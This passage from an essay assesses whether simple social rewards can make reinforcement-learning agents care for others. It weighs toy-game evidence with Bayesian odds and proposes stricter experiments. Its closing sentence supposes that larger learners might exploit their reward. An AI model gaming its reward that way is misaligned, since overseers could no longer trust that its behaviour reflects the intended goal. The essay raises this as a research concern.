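| Result | Probability if true | Probability if false | Odds multiplied by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, success | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 23% |
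| Ordinary game, failure | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Harder test, success | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| Harder test, failure | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 12% |

Ten independent successes in ordinary games would multiply the odds of the hypothesis by about 5.6, raising its probability from 20% to 58%. But the experiments are far from independent, because many use Cleanup or Harvest and many share a formula. Once inequity aversion has worked in one game, it is likely to work in a similar game whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the second success adds almost no evidence. Tuning the weights until agents cooperate also weakens the evidence, because it makes success likely even if the hypothesis is false.

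Defenders of toy experiments can reply that the experiments should instead be judged as existence proofs. If someone claims that no simple reward could lead an agent to give up food for a partner that can never help it in return, one working example refutes the claim, however many other games fail. Such examples also give researchers a mechanism they can analyze, as Yoshida and Man did with empathy.

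This defense is sound, but it establishes only the weak form of the hypothesis, that short reward functions can lead agents to help others at a loss to themselves. Proving the strong form by example would require an agent with something like human care. People are the only known agents of that kind, and how compact their innate drives are is the very question in dispute.

The defense also protects the hypothesis from some critics, because if success in a toy world is weak evidence for human-like care, failure there may be weak evidence against it. The table treats failure in an ordinary game as serious, which assumes that even small networks would nearly always succeed if the hypothesis were true. If they would succeed only 80% of the time, the same rate as if it were false, neither success nor failure would be evidence for or against the hypothesis.

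### Experiments that would tell us more

In a better experiment, researchers would develop the social reward in a few games, then freeze the formula, the weights and everything else they supply before testing it in games they had never used for tuning. They would train new agents in each game with the same reward. This would show whether one short specification works across many games or whether each game needs its own.

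Testing whether a trained agent's own behavior carries over requires an agent that can act in more than one environment. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer a useful model in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, which tests agents with new partners in new environments, using Overcooked and a foraging task. They point out that research on unfamiliar partners has mostly kept the environment the same. Their agents share a goal with their partners, so the study concerns coordination. The same design, with conflicting interests and a social reward added, would be a much harder test than Melting Pot.

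Researchers could make the test even harder by including a need that never came up in training. Agents might learn to feed hungry partners and then meet one that has plenty of food but is stuck behind a door. As in the earlier tests of motive, the partner should be unable to repay the agents, and the agents should be able to recognize its need and to look away.

The comparison groups matter as much as the test. One group could train with an equally short reward that has no social content, such as a curiosity bonus, which might lead agents to open doors regardless of whether this helps anyone. Another could meet a partner that prefers to stay behind the door. An agent that opens the door for this partner anyway has either just learned to open doors or is imposing its own preferences on the partner. Scores should include how well the partner does by its own reward, since the contest winners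 showed the problem with counting only the agents' earnings.

Finally, researchers could repeat the experiment with learners of several sizes, none of them trained on human writing. If larger learners helped more in unfamiliar situations and used fewer shortcuts, that would be evidence that a simple reward can produce something like care as learners get larger. If they instead became better at exploiting the reward, that would be a concrete example of the problem Yudkowsky and Soares predict.
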